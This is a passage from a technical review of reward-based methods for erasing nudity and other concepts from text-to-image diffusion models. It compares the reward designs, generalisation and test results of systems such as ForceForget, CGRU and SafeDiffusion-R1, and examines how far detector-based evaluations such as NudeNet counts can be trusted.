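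The target may also encourage a fault that two of the same researchers had criticised in other methods. In the ShieldDiff paper, Han and colleagues noted that the irrelevant pictures from SalUn and Selective Amnesia closely resembled what Stable Diffusion draws for "a photo of a person wearing clothes". ForceForget's target is almost identical to that prompt. A generator trained towards it could also start drawing clothed people that don't match the user's prompt, and the self-written caption would do little to prevent this.

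### Changing the balance

ForceForget multiplies the safety reward by $\lambda_1$ and the alignment reward by $\lambda_2$ before adding them:

$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{safe}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{align}}.$$

A larger $\lambda_1$ should remove more nudity, and a larger $\lambda_2$ should preserve more of everything else. Han and Li tried three settings for 60 epochs each, this time measuring the CLIP score on 3,000 captions. The table adds the number of unsafe pictures that each NRR implies.

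| λ1, λ2 | NRR (%) | Unsafe pictures out of 931 | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 81.95 | 168 | 30.997 |
| 1, 1 | 97.96 | 19 | 30.786 |
| 1, 2 | 91.41 | 80 | 30.900 |

Doubling the weight on safety had the opposite of the expected effect on both safety and alignment. It produced almost nine times as many unsafe pictures as the balanced setting, and it gave the best CLIP score on harmless captions even though alignment had relatively less weight.

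Han and Li take this to mean that the balanced setting erases best, but the runs with a single reward make that doubtful. With only the safety reward, NRR was 96.13% after 50 epochs. If the balance caused these results, erasure would have to work well with equal weights, fail when safety counted double, and work well again when only safety counted. More likely, the run at (2, 1) went badly by chance or learned slowly. As with the tests of α and β, each setting was run once, so (1, 1) is a reasonable default, but there is no good evidence that it is the best.

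Even with many repeated runs, adjusting the weights might not shift the balance between the two rewards predictably. Scaling both rewards to the range from 0 to 1 doesn't give them equal influence, because training responds to differences between the pictures in a batch. In the invented ForceForget example, the nude woman and the woman in a dress differ by 0.87 in safety reward and only 0.05 in alignment reward, so the detector's score determines which picture ranks higher at all three settings.

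Later in training, two pictures of clothed people might have safety rewards of 0.95 and 0.96 and alignment rewards of 0.275 and 0.225. The second picture scores 0.01 higher on safety but 0.05 lower on alignment, so with equal weights the first has the higher total. Training can therefore focus mostly on safety at first and mostly on alignment later, even though $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ stay the same. A developer who wanted a constant balance could standardise each reward separately within the batch before adding them, but once all the pictures were safe, this would also magnify trivial differences in the detector's scores.

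Another option is to multiply the rewards. Han and colleagues test finished generators by multiplying the CLIP score by one minus the highest nudity score in the picture. In a sum, a high safety reward can make up for a poor match, but a product is low if either part is low. In the beach example, multiplying the safety rewards by the matches gives 0.015 for the nude woman, 0.234 for the woman in a dress and 0.049 for the teapot. The teapot now scores far below the woman in a dress, whereas their sums were fairly close. Han and colleagues use the product only for testing, so how well it would work as a training reward is unknown.

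### Steering the prompt towards safety

SafeDiffusion-R1 uses a direction from unsafe to safe text instead of a detector. The direction comes from the text encodings of HPSv2, a CLIP-style model trained on human preferences between images. Kumar and colleagues encode five safe phrases, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", and three unsafe ones, such as "pornographic material". They subtract the average unsafe encoding from the average safe one and scale the result to length 1 to get the safe direction, $v$.

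The same direction serves to check the prompt. If the prompt's encoding, $z_T$, points away from $v$, so that $z_T \cdot v < 0$, the program treats the prompt as unsafe and shifts its encoding:

$$z_T' = \frac{z_T + \gamma v}{\|z_T + \gamma v\|}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the steering strength, set to 0.5 in the experiments. The reward is the match between the image's encoding, $z_I$, and the shifted encoding. For a harmless prompt, the reward uses the prompt's unshifted encoding instead. The generator always receives the original prompt, so it has to learn to produce a safe image even when the prompt is unsafe.

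Multiplying out the reward for an unsafe prompt shows what the shift does:

$$z_I \cdot z_T' = \frac{z_I \cdot z_T + \gamma\,(z_I \cdot v)}{\|z_T + \gamma v\|}.$$

The first term in the numerator measures how well the picture matches the user's prompt. The second is large when the picture resembles the safe phrases more than the unsafe ones, so it works like the score of a simple detector built from eight phrases. The denominator depends only on the prompt, and GRPO compares pictures from the same prompt, so standardising cancels it. Steering therefore amounts to adding an alignment reward and a safety reward, with $\gamma$ as the weight on safety.

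The next table applies this to the three beach pictures, using invented scores and leaving out the denominator. The last column shows the penalty-only reward, which is the match to the unsafe prompt multiplied by −1.

| Picture | Match to prompt | Match to safe direction | Steered reward | Penalty-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nude woman on a beach | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.25 | −0.30 |
| Woman in a dress on a beach | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.285 | −0.26 |
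| Teapot | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.05 |

Under steering, the picture of the woman in a dress scores highest because it still mostly matches the prompt and is safer. With a strength of 0.2, the nude picture would score higher, 0.28 to 0.27, so the strength has to be large enough to outweigh that picture's better match. Under the penalty-only reward, the teapot scores highest of the pictures, and shapeless noise might score even higher.

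In a test of different strengths, Kumar and colleagues found that the shifted prompts scored higher on safety as the strength increased, for several ways of wording the prompts. But this follows from the formula, since adding more of $v$ to an encoding always moves it closer to $v$. The useful evidence comes from the generators they trained with different rewards:

| Reward | Harmless prompts | Unsafe prompts | CLIP score | FID | Mean unsafe score |
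|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | – | – | 27.07 | 90.91 | 0.99 |
| Match minus unsafe match | 100,000 | 1,900 | 28.23 | 93.27 | 0.816 |
| Match minus unsafe match | 2,000 | 1,900 | 28.41 | 91.84 | 0.700 |
| Match minus unsafe match | 7,000 | 1,900 | 28.76 | 99.59 | 0.246 |
| Same, with LLaVA penalty | 7,000 | 1,900 | 28.44 | 103.40 | 0.151 |
| Penalty only | – | 1,500 | 23.31 | 167.49 | 0.018 |
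| Steering | 7,000 | 1,900 | 28.74 | 98.52 | 0.002 |

The generator trained with only the penalty is an extreme case of the teapot problem. Its images were blurred and structureless, with collapsed colours, and matched neither safe nor unsafe prompts. The run would still pass a test that measured only nudity.

The harmless prompts in the steering run are probably only part of the reason its pictures stayed faithful to the prompt. Kumar and colleagues also trained a generator by steering with nudity prompts alone and tested it on GenEval, a benchmark of prompts about the number, colour and position of objects. It scored 44.1%, slightly above the original generator's 42.1%. Steering can apparently preserve a generator's ability to follow harmless prompts even when it isn't trained on them.

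The fairest comparison in the table is between steering and the third "match minus unsafe match" run, because both used the same numbers of prompts. Their FID and CLIP scores were nearly equal, but the unsafe score was 0.246 in one and 0.002 in the other. Different encoders may explain part of that gap. Kumar and colleagues label the subtraction reward SafeCLIP, the name of a CLIP model trained to remove NSFW concepts, whereas steering uses HPSv2.

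The three subtraction runs don't show a clear effect of the number of harmless prompts, since the middle number gave by far the lowest unsafe score. The run with 100,000 harmless prompts is also hard to interpret, because the table lists 1,900 unsafe prompts for it while the appendix says it used only positive prompts. If the appendix is right, nothing in the reward discouraged nudity, so that run's high unsafe score isn't surprising.

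Steering also worsened FID on COCO captions, from 37.35 to 52.28, though the CLIP score barely moved, from 0.313 to 0.311. Kumar and colleagues attribute the rise in FID to training on generated pictures, which differ from COCO's photographs, and think it reflects changed statistics more than worse pictures. They could be right, but FID alone can't separate a change in statistics from a drop in quality.

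The choice of phrases matters too. When Kumar and colleagues used a larger, more varied set, the GenEval score fell to 10.8%. They don't explain why, but their longer list of safe phrases includes "a delicious food photograph" and "a cute animal photo". These phrases could make the safe direction point partly towards food and animals, and the generator would then earn a higher reward for drawing them when someone asked for a nude.

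## Overfitting to one concept

A model overfits when it learns its training examples so closely that it does worse on anything else. For a generator trained with a nudity detector, this can mean three things. The generator may produce less nudity but just as much violence, because the reward didn't measure violence. It may stop drawing nudes for the training prompts but still draw them when the prompts are worded differently. Or it may stop drawing harmless things that resemble nudity, such as people in swimsuits.

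The effect of training can spread too little and miss differently worded prompts, or spread too far and suppress swimsuits, so reducing one error can make the other worse.

### Harms the reward doesn't measure

NudeNet has no label for violence, so its scores don't directly train a generator to produce less of it. SafeDiffusion-R1 gives the best evidence of how such training affects other harms, because Kumar and colleagues trained two versions on the same kinds of prompts with different rewards. The only harmful prompts in the training set were about nudity.

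Both rewards use steering. The main version computes the safe direction from safe and unsafe phrases, while the other uses only the unsafe phrases, apparently with an empty prompt in place of the safe ones. Kumar and colleagues then generated pictures from the I2P prompts and measured the percentage that Q16 flagged as inappropriate:

| I2P category | Untrained generator | Main version | Unsafe phrases only |
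|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 44.2 | 16.02 | 30.74 |
| Harassment | 37.5 | 25.12 | 39.56 |
| Violence | 46.3 | 17.33 | 32.01 |
| Self-harm | 47.9 | 15.86 | 36.83 |
| Sexual | 60.2 | 11.60 | 27.18 |
| Shocking | 59.5 | 14.60 | 26.17 |
| Illegal activity | 40.0 | 26.00 | 40.44 |
| Overall | 48.9 | 18.07 | 33.43 |

The main version improved in every category, which is strong evidence that training against nudity can also reduce other harms. The version with only unsafe phrases also improved overall, but it did much worse than the main version in every category, and slightly worse than the untrained generator on harassment and illegal activity.

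NudeNet ranks the two versions the other way round. It found 31 exposed body parts in the main version's pictures and 15 in those from the version with only unsafe phrases. Their inappropriate rates were 18.07% and 33.43%, respectively. The paper's abstract gives 15 detections and an 18.07% inappropriate rate as results of one method, but they come from different versions.

The difference between 15 and 31 detections also matters less than it seems, because only three in each version were of female breasts, genitals or buttocks. Nearly all the rest were of feet, bellies and armpits.

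On sexual prompts, the version with fewer nudity detections had more than twice the Q16 rate. The two measures can differ because Q16, unlike NudeNet, isn't aimed at sexual content. If a sexual prompt produces a grim picture of dressed people, Q16 may flag it while NudeNet detects no nudity.

### Why one version improved more

Kumar and colleagues attribute the gap to the reward being too restrictive without safe phrases. A more specific cause may be that the safe phrases make the safe direction point away from violence as well. The unsafe phrases mention only sex and nudity, but one of the safe phrases is "an image with no nudity, no gore, no weapons", and another describes a non-violent image.

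Suppose an encoding had only two numbers, one for nudity and one for violence. The safe phrases might average (−0.6, −0.5) and the unsafe ones (0.8, 0). The safe direction would be

$$v = \frac{(-0.6,\,-0.5) - (0.8,\,0)}{\|(-1.4,\,-0.5)\|} \approx (-0.94,\,-0.34).$$

If an empty prompt at (0, 0) replaced the safe phrases, the direction would be (−1, 0). A bloody picture of a dressed person, encoded as (0, 0.5), would score 0 on this direction, so it would not be discouraged. The direction based on the safe phrases would discourage the picture by giving it a score of −0.17.

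This explanation has two problems. First, CLIP-style encoders often handle negation badly, so they may encode "no gore, no weapons" much like "gore, weapons". Second, training compares pictures made from the same prompt, and a prompt for a nude rarely produces gore, so the pictures would seldom differ much along the violence part of the direction.

The safe phrases may matter more because they describe something to draw. A generator that learns to answer nudity prompts with wholesome pictures could also answer grim prompts that way. Similarly, when Clark and colleagues trained a generator on the names of 45 animals, with a reward based on human preferences, the resulting style carried over to other subjects.

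If that is the cause, some of the improvement could come from bland pictures that don't match the prompt. Kumar and colleagues don't report how well the pictures matched the prompts in each category. The overlap between categories may also have helped both versions, because an I2P prompt can have several labels. If a prompt is labeled both violent and sexual, removing the nudity may be enough to change how Q16 classifies the picture.

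Researchers could separate these explanations by training a version whose safe phrases mention only clothing, such as "a fully dressed person". If violence fell just as far, the words about gore and weapons would not be the reason. Repeated runs would also help. The gap is between 11 and 21 points in all seven categories, but these results aren't independent because they all come from the same two generators.

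### Adding a second harm

Han and Li tried to cover violence directly by training ForceForget to erase both "nudity" and "violence". They measured the result with a fine-tuned version of Q16. The share of inappropriate pictures fell from 34.4% to 12.1% on violence prompts and from 35.6% to 13.2% on sexual ones. The share fell about as much for harms they hadn't targeted, from 32.5% to 9.5% for hate and from 36.5% to 10.2% for illegal activity. MACE, a supervised erasure method, did slightly better on violence, at 11.2%. These rates aren't comparable with those for SafeDiffusion-R1, because the two papers report quite different rates for the untrained generator.

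Han and Li don't explain how the reward scored violence. The safety reward they describe uses only the "neutral" and "porn" scores. A classifier with no class for violence could easily score a bloody picture of dressed people as neutral, and the safety reward would then favour it. The alignment reward may account for most of the result, since it favours ordinary pictures of clothed people. Or they may have changed the safety reward for this run without describing the change. They give no Q16 results for the generator trained on nudity alone, so the effect of adding "violence" is unknown.

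An NSFW classifier's scores couldn't guide the erasure of artists and objects, so Han and Li used only the alignment reward for those. They compared pictures from the trained and original generators using LPIPS, which measures visual difference and gives identical pictures a score of 0. After they erased Van Gogh's style, pictures in that style differed by 0.46 on average, and pictures in other artists' styles by 0.12. The training procedure therefore works for other concepts, but each one needs a reward that responds to it.

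Han and Lee include other harms from the start, in both the reward and the prompts. They train their controller on 200 I2P prompts from each of the seven categories and 1,400 harmless COCO captions. On other I2P prompts from the same categories, the share of unsafe pictures fell from 41% to 21%. But they keep the generator's weights frozen, so the result doesn't show how well such a broad reward would work for training the generator itself.

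### Four training words

If ForceForget's generator had learned to produce safe images only for its four training words, it would still generate nudes for the many prompts that lead to nudity without containing those words.

Han and Li tested this with two sets of prompts. The first has 200 prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts that users wrote for Stable Diffusion. Han and Li call these prompts explicit, but the wording looked mostly harmless. They chose prompts with a low NSFW score for the text (0 to 0.3) and a very high one for the picture (0.97 to 1).

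The second set, which they call "implicit", contains the names of ten artists, including Gustav Klimt and Milo Manara, and a few phrases such as "painting of lust personification". They generated ten pictures for each. The untrained generator had a nudity removal rate of 78.0% on the first set and 66.1% on the second. ForceForget reached 100% on both.

This is good evidence that the training affected much more than four words. It doesn't show that ForceForget generalises better than other methods, though, because several of them also came close to 100%. The sets are also small, so even with no failures in 200 pictures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.5%. Many of the implicit prompts also ask for paintings, and classifiers often miss nudity in paintings.

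ForceForget's removal rate of about 98% on I2P's sexual prompts supports the same conclusion, because many of those prompts don't mention nudity. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) examines four of them and finds that the pictures all have a classical or painterly look, which suggests that hints about style produced the nudity.

LoRA may explain why so few words are enough, because it changes weights that the generator uses for every prompt. If "naked" and "gustav klimt" produce bare bodies through some of the same weights, an update that makes this less likely for one prompt also makes it less likely for the other. The training pictures are also more varied than the prompts, since each word can produce many different bodies, poses and settings, and the detector scores them all.

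### Broader sets of prompts

CGRU's prompts are closer to what people type. Vysotskyi and colleagues had LLaVA describe each picture from an NSFW dataset in 15 to 25 words. They told it to mention any nudity, revealing clothing or suggestive poses, and to make the sentence sound like a Stable Diffusion prompt. Kumar and colleagues had the chatbot Grok write their roughly 1,900 nudity prompts, which cover both men and women.

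These larger sets don't seem to have produced a clear advantage on I2P. NudeNet found 38 exposed body parts in ForceForget's pictures, 40 in CGRU's and 31 in those from SafeDiffusion-R1's main version. But the systems also differ in their rewards, training time and added layers, so the comparison is weak. A better experiment would train ForceForget twice with the same reward, once on the four words and once on CGRU's captions.

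Kumar and colleagues also tried a much broader set of more than 30,000 prompts covering several harms. They report a nudity rate of 0.5% and a GenEval score of 48.8%, compared with 47.8% for the main version. They consider this their best balance between safety and following prompts, but the GenEval gain is small for such a large increase in prompts.

Test results also depend on how closely the test prompts resemble the training prompts. Han and Lee train and test on different prompts from the same benchmark, so the controller has already seen prompts much like the ones in the test. ForceForget trains on one-word prompts, which look nothing like I2P's long descriptions. Good results on I2P are therefore stronger evidence that ForceForget can handle unfamiliar wording than that Han and Lee's controller can.

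### Harmless pictures that resemble nudity

The swimsuit experiment by Clark and colleagues is a simple example of training whose effects may have spread too far. After training, the images showed swimsuits laid flat instead of people wearing them. Clark and colleagues count this as a success because the prompt is ambiguous and they consider the garment alone the safer reading.

A swimsuit laid flat is a reasonable response to a one-word prompt, and the user can ask for a person. But a person in a swimsuit isn't nude, and an online clothes shop might see the missing person as a fault. The important test would be a prompt such as "a woman in a swimsuit teaching a child to swim". If the generator still draws both people, training has only changed its default, but if it leaves them out, training has removed harmless content. Clark and colleagues don't report a test like this.

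They did find a clear case of overgeneralising with a different reward. After training on human preferences, which tend to favour detailed pictures, the generator sometimes drew them even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

NudeNet's results roughly measure the same problem for nudity. It labels explicit body parts, but also feet, bellies, armpits and male breasts, which Han and Li don't count as unsafe. The table splits each paper's I2P detections into these two groups. The "before" figures are the ones each paper reports for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

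| System | Explicit parts, before | After | Other parts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForceForget | 364 | 10 | 446 | 28 |
| CGRU | 320 | 26 | 423 | 14 |
| SafeDiffusion-R1, main version | 258 | 3 | 388 | 28 |
| SafeDiffusion-R1, unsafe phrases only | 258 | 3 | 388 | 12 |

All four generators lost more than 90% of the non-explicit body parts. CGRU removed a larger share of these (97%) than of the explicit parts (92%). A developer would want some of this loss, because putting clothes on a nude figure also covers the belly. But in ForceForget's pictures, detections of bare male chests fell from 71 to 0 and of bare feet from 66 to 1. I2P can't show how much of the loss was unnecessary, because its prompts tend to produce nudity. Prompts about swimming, yoga or the beach would be a fairer test.

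### Losing related objects

Vysotskyi and colleagues measured unwanted losses more systematically, though for objects rather than nudity. They trained CGRU to erase each of 20 kinds of object, including dogs, fish and towers. The reward came from a classifier for those 20 classes and was higher when the target class was less probable. For each class, they trained only on that class's 80 prompts, so nothing rewarded the generator for keeping the others.

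Each trained generator then received prompts for all 20 objects in 51 artistic styles and produced 20 pictures of each combination, or 20,400 in total. A separate classifier no longer recognised the erased object in 95.37% of the pictures that should have shown it. It recognised the other objects in 81.64% of the pictures that should have shown them. SalUn, a supervised method, erased the target object less often (86.91%) but preserved the other objects much more often (96.35%).

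The losses depended heavily on which object was erased. After CGRU erased rabbits, the classifier still recognised 96.42% of the other objects, so it can identify nearly all of them when the generator draws them well. After CGRU erased fish, it recognised only 64.76%. The difference is as large as if the generator had completely lost six of the other 19 classes, so the damage probably went beyond close relatives such as frogs and jellyfish.

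The generator tended to lose more of the other objects when CGRU erased a class more thoroughly. It kept an average of 77% of the other objects for the six classes erased most completely, and 87% for the six erased least completely. Training time may be part of the reason, since runs lasted between 100 and 250 epochs depending on the class. Vysotskyi and colleagues acknowledge that they included no reward for keeping other content and suggest combining several rewards in future work.

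The human body is an obvious neighbouring class for a nudity detector, although there is no clear list of such classes. Han and Li tested whether ForceForget could still draw recognisable people by asking it for 110 celebrities, using five prompts for each celebrity and generating five pictures per prompt. A face recognition program identified the right person in 90.7% of the 2,750 pictures, the second-best result among the methods they compared. MACE and another method, Co-Erasing, often failed to produce the right face.

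This is reassuring about faces, but it doesn't show whether the generator can still draw a dancer, a swimmer or a wrestler. The alignment reward probably helped too, because its target sentence describes a clothed person. A generator trained on the safety reward alone might do worse.

### When nudity is appropriate

Some nudity is harmless, as in a medical illustration, a picture of breastfeeding or a figure study for an art class. Han and Li, Vysotskyi et al. and Kumar et al. don't report results for medical or breastfeeding prompts. Han and Li do test artists' names, but they count every picture without nudity as a success. One of those artists, William-Adolphe Bouguereau, painted both nudes and clothed peasant girls. A user who asks for his style might want either, and the nudity removal rate doesn't measure whether the picture still looks like his work.

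A reward that depends only on the picture can't take the user's purpose into account. If the detector gives a breast the same score in a clinical diagram as in pornography, training discourages both. A developer could add medical prompts to the training set and reward the resulting images only for matching the prompt. But the generator would then learn to produce nudity in response to medical wording, and anyone who wanted pornography could phrase the request that way.

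## Test results and how far they can be trusted

Training with a safety reward removes most of the nudity that Stable Diffusion generates, but figures from different papers are less comparable than they look. In the most common test, researchers generate an image for each of the 4,703 I2P prompts and count the exposed body parts that NudeNet finds. ForceForget, CGRU and SafeDiffusion-R1 all report this count with a threshold of 0.6 and use Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the baseline.

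| System | Body parts, baseline | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForceForget | 810 | 38 | 95.3% |
| CGRU | 743 | 40 | 94.6% |
| SafeDiffusion-R1, main version | 646 | 31 | 95.2% |
| SafeDiffusion-R1, unsafe phrases only | 646 | 15 | 97.7% |

The totals count body parts, not pictures, so one picture of two naked people can add four or more.

### Why the baselines differ

Three tests of the same generator with the same prompts, detector and threshold should give similar counts, but the three counts range from 646 to 810. Some variation is normal because every picture starts from random noise. For the untrained generator, Han and Li report 294 exposed female breasts, while Kumar and colleagues report 183. If detections were independent, chance would typically separate two such counts by about 22, but the gap is 111. One picture can contain several detections, which makes the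 counts vary more, but probably not five times as much.

Differences in set-up are a more likely cause. The papers cite different sources for NudeNet: the original project as of 2022, the same project as of 2024, and a 2023 version from another developer. If these versions score pictures differently, a threshold of 0.6 is stricter with one than with another. The pictures may differ too. Gandikota and colleagues used the random seeds supplied with I2P, which fix the starting noise, and a guidance scale of 7.5, which sets how strongly the prompt influences the picture. Kumar and colleagues also list 7.5, but Han and Li list 4.5 for training and give no separate value for testing.

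Dividing each result by its own baseline helps, but it doesn't put the papers on a common scale. Han and Li's count is higher than the CGRU paper's for Stable Diffusion 1.4 (810 against 743) but lower for version 2.1 (485 against 586), so no single factor could convert one paper's counts to the other's.

Some comparisons within a single paper have the same problem. Han and Li report 176 body parts for CA, a supervised erasure method, while the other two papers report 838. The 838 is higher than either paper's baseline, which would mean that CA increased the nudity it was meant to erase. Those two papers also report identical counts in all eight body-part categories for CA and several other methods. Separate tests would almost never match so exactly, so these rows probably come from an earlier publication.

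CGRU's baseline may also come from another source. Vysotskyi and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, but their table gives counts only for versions 1.4 and 2.1. The fall from 743 to 40 therefore compares two different generators, possibly tested with different settings. The reduction is too large for these differences to explain most of it, but a difference of a few points between CGRU and another system means little.

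Running every method in the same set-up would make their results comparable. *eval-unlearn* (2026) provides a shared program that applies erasure methods to one base model, measures them in nine ways, and publishes the settings with the results. It supports methods that fine-tune the generator, so it should be possible to add reward-trained generators.

### What the totals contain

Similar detection totals can come from very different images. ForceForget has 38 detections, 28 of which are feet, bellies and armpits. CGRU has 40, but 26 of them are explicit: 17 female breasts, seven buttocks and two male genitals.

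The next table compares the reward-trained systems with some of the strongest other methods in each paper. "Explicit" means female breasts, genitals and buttocks.

| Paper | Method | All body parts | Explicit parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForceForget | ForceForget | 38 | 10 |
| | DuMo | 45 | 19 |
| | Co-Erasing | 53 | 16 |
| | RECE | 92 | 19 |
| | MACE | 117 | 19 |
| CGRU | SAeUron | 18 | 8 |
| | AdvUnlearn | 23 | 2 |
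| | CPE | 40 | 11 |
| | CGRU | 40 | 26 |
| | MACE | 109 | 25 |
| SafeDiffusion-R1 | Unsafe phrases only | 15 | 3 |
| | SAeUron | 18 | 8 |
| | AdvUnlearn | 23 | 2 |
| | Main version | 31 | 3 |
| | CPE | 40 | 11 |

The CGRU paper gives totals of 28 for AdvUnlearn and 111 for MACE, but its counts for the separate body parts add up to 23 and 109. The SafeDiffusion-R1 paper also gives 23 and 109, so the table uses those totals.

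The total number of detections can give a misleading ranking. In the ForceForget paper, MACE has 117 detections and DuMo has 45, but both have 19 explicit ones. Nearly all of the difference comes from feet, bellies and armpits. A low total therefore partly reflects how thoroughly a method covers people up.

### Whether reward training beats other methods

ForceForget has the lowest count in its own paper by either measure, but CGRU does not have the lowest in its paper. SAeUron, which uses a sparse autoencoder to find and suppress the generator's internal features for a concept, has less than half of CGRU's total. Four of the ten other methods have fewer explicit detections than CGRU.

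The version of SafeDiffusion-R1 trained with only unsafe phrases has the fewest total detections, 15, but the main version has more than SAeUron or AdvUnlearn, a supervised method that uses adversarial training. For explicit body parts, AdvUnlearn has two detections and each version of SafeDiffusion-R1 has three. With counts this small, a second set of random seeds could easily reverse the order.

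These results put reward training among the best methods for removing nudity, but they don't show that it is better than the strongest supervised methods. Two systems in the table were trained on an NSFW classifier's scores. ForceForget came first in its own comparison, and CGRU came fifth on explicit parts.

Results on prompts designed to defeat safety training are also mixed. An attack raised the attacker's success rate against CGRU from 0% to 9.67%, compared with 2.11% for EraseDiff, the most resistant of the other methods. ForceForget did better, with a nudity removal rate (NRR) of at least 99.6% on each of three published sets of attack prompts, the highest in its paper.

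### Testing with the training detector

A test is less informative when it uses the same detector that supplied the reward, because the score would improve even if the generator had only switched from nudity the detector recognises to nudity it misses.

Han and colleagues used NudeNet both to train ShieldDiff and to test it, so the test could be biased. They report an NRR of 97.8% on the sexual prompts in I2P, 97.6% on prompts from DiffusionDB and 97.73% on a third list of NSFW prompts. ShieldDiff didn't score highest on any of the three. On I2P, SalUn reached 100% and Gandikota and colleagues' ESD reached 99.14%. With one picture for each of the 931 prompts, that would be about 20 unsafe pictures for ShieldDiff, eight for ESD and none for SalUn. The other methods hadn't trained on NudeNet's scores, so any bias in the test should have favoured ShieldDiff.

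ShieldDiff's advantage is that its pictures stay closer to the prompt. The combined measure from Han and colleagues multiplies prompt match by safety. ShieldDiff scored 25.27 on this measure for I2P, ahead of ESD at 23.90. It also came first on DiffusionDB, but fourth on the third list. This measure favours ShieldDiff even more directly than NRR does, because it combines CLIP and NudeNet, the two models that supplied the training reward.

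In a test with attack prompts, NudeNet flagged 3.3% of ShieldDiff's pictures. Han and colleagues checked the flagged pictures by eye and found that every flag was a false alarm. NudeNet flagged 6.8% and 18.7% of the pictures from two other methods, but Han and colleagues don't report checking those, so the true gap between the methods could be smaller or larger. Checking only flagged pictures also can't reveal nudity that NudeNet missed, which is the main concern for a generator trained on NudeNet's scores.

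### Testing with a different detector

ForceForget and CGRU avoid this problem because they use whole-picture classifiers' scores for training and NudeNet for testing. A generator that had only learned to exploit the training classifier's mistakes would probably still produce body parts that NudeNet recognises. The large falls in NudeNet's counts are therefore good evidence that these generators produce less nudity.

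A second detector can't rule out weaknesses it shares with the first. Classifiers often miss painted nudes, for example, so both detectors could count few nudes in the output of a generator that had moved from photographs to paintings. A second detector is most useful when its design and training data are very different from the first one's.

Han and Lee's main results use the controller's two training detectors, NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service. In an appendix, they repeated the evaluation with Q16, which was not used in the training reward. The table shows the share of unsafe pictures from ordinary I2P prompts. SAFREE is another method that leaves the generator's weights unchanged.

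| Generator | Test detectors | No safety method | SAFREE | Han and Lee's controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Training detectors | 41% | 21% | 21% |
| | Q16 | 43% | 23% | 20% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Training detectors | 42% | 20% | 19% |
| | Q16 | 44% | 22% | 18% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | Training detectors | 44% | 23% | 23% |
| | Q16 | 45% | 22% | 22% |

The controller's results look slightly better under Q16 on all three generators, whereas they should look worse if it had mainly learned to satisfy its training detectors. This is reassuring about the overall reduction, but it is weaker evidence for the lead over SAFREE. With 647 test prompts, chance alone could produce a three-point gap between two independent sets of pictures. Han and Lee report a statistically significant advantage over SAFREE on all three generators, but they calculated it from the training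 detectors' scores.

The Q16 check is also weakest for nudity, because Q16 isn't aimed at sexual content. For that reason, *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses it only for the other six I2P categories. Han and Lee give one Q16 figure for all seven categories together, so it is better evidence that the controller reduces violence and other harms than that it reduces nudity. Q16 isn't completely separate from the training either, because it is built on CLIP, and the controller's final reward includes a CLIP match and a beauty score that may also rely on CLIP.

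For SafeDiffusion-R1, NudeNet is a more independent test than Q16, because Q16 and the reward both use CLIP-style encodings. NudeNet's count of nudity detections fell by more than 95%, so the evidence for the reduction in nudity doesn't depend on that shared design.

### False alarms when little nudity is left

Using a separate detector doesn't help if that detector often flags harmless pictures. *VisualErase* (2026) reports 118 test cases in which an attack tried to bring nudity back. NudeNet flagged 36 of them at a threshold of 0.45, but a stricter check for recognisable explicit anatomy found none. The false alarms included male torsos, blurred patches, people with clothes on, armour and puppets.

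On 83 pictures with known labels, the stricter procedure raised no false alarms but missed four of the 19 positive ones. A few of the 36 flags could therefore have been correct, but most were probably wrong.

That rate can't be applied directly to the I2P results, which use other prompts and a higher threshold, but even a much lower rate would matter there. If NudeNet wrongly flagged one picture in 200, it would flag about 24 of the 4,703 pictures from a generator that never drew nudity. The best systems have totals between 15 and 40, so false alarms could account for much of the difference between them. At the same rate, false alarms would be only a small part of the baselines' totals of 646 to 810, so the large reductions are more trustworthy than the ranking of the best methods.

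Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more nudity. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* uses a threshold of 0.8 because of NudeNet's false alarms. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) uses 0.45.

Detectors also miss nudity that is easy to see. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) describes a manual check of a nudity detector on 300 nude pictures from each of several sources, all deliberately chosen to be clearly recognisable. The detector missed exposed body parts and reported ones that weren't there.

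Some researchers now add a multimodal language model as a judge because it can consider the whole scene. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) uses such a model as its main test and NudeNet for comparison with older work. Such a judge should help with puppets and armour, but these models also make mistakes, and their labels depend on how the researcher words the question.

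### What human reviewers could add

People can settle many of these cases by looking at the pictures. For *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), five students labelled 20,000 pictures as nude or not nude. The pictures came from ten erasure methods, which each produced 20 pictures for each of 100 prompts. The students' labels supported the main result from the automatic detectors, which suggests that detectors can correctly identify large differences between methods.

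Using 20 pictures per prompt also makes the test more likely to detect prompts that only occasionally produce nudity. If a prompt produces nudity in one picture out of 20 on average, a test with one picture would usually record it as safe, but a user who generated 20 pictures would have about a 64% chance of seeing at least one nude.

None of the five studies of reward-trained systems reports a human evaluation on this scale, though Vysotskyi and colleagues suggest it as a possible addition. One person could check ForceForget's 38 detections in a few minutes, since they come from at most 38 pictures. Finding the nudity that NudeNet missed would take longer. If a reviewer looked at 300 randomly chosen unflagged pictures and found no nudity, up to about 1% of all the unflagged pictures could still contain it. That would be around 47 of the 4,703 pictures, more than NudeNet flagged.

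### The cost in image quality

The next table shows each safety result beside the change in image quality. It shows CLIP scores multiplied by 100 where a paper reports them as decimals.

| System | Safety result | FID, before | FID, after | CLIP, before | CLIP, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldDiff | NRR of 97.8% | 19.59 | 24.63 | 26.39 | 26.25 |
| ForceForget | 810 to 38 body parts | 19.59 | 26.73 | 31.33 | 30.53 |
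| CGRU | 743 to 40 body parts | – | – | 31.34 | 30.27 |
| SafeDiffusion-R1, main version | 646 to 31 body parts | 37.35 | 52.28 | 31.3 | 31.1 |
| SafeDiffusion-R1, unsafe phrases only | 646 to 15 body parts | 37.35 | 48.50 | 31.3 | 31.2 |
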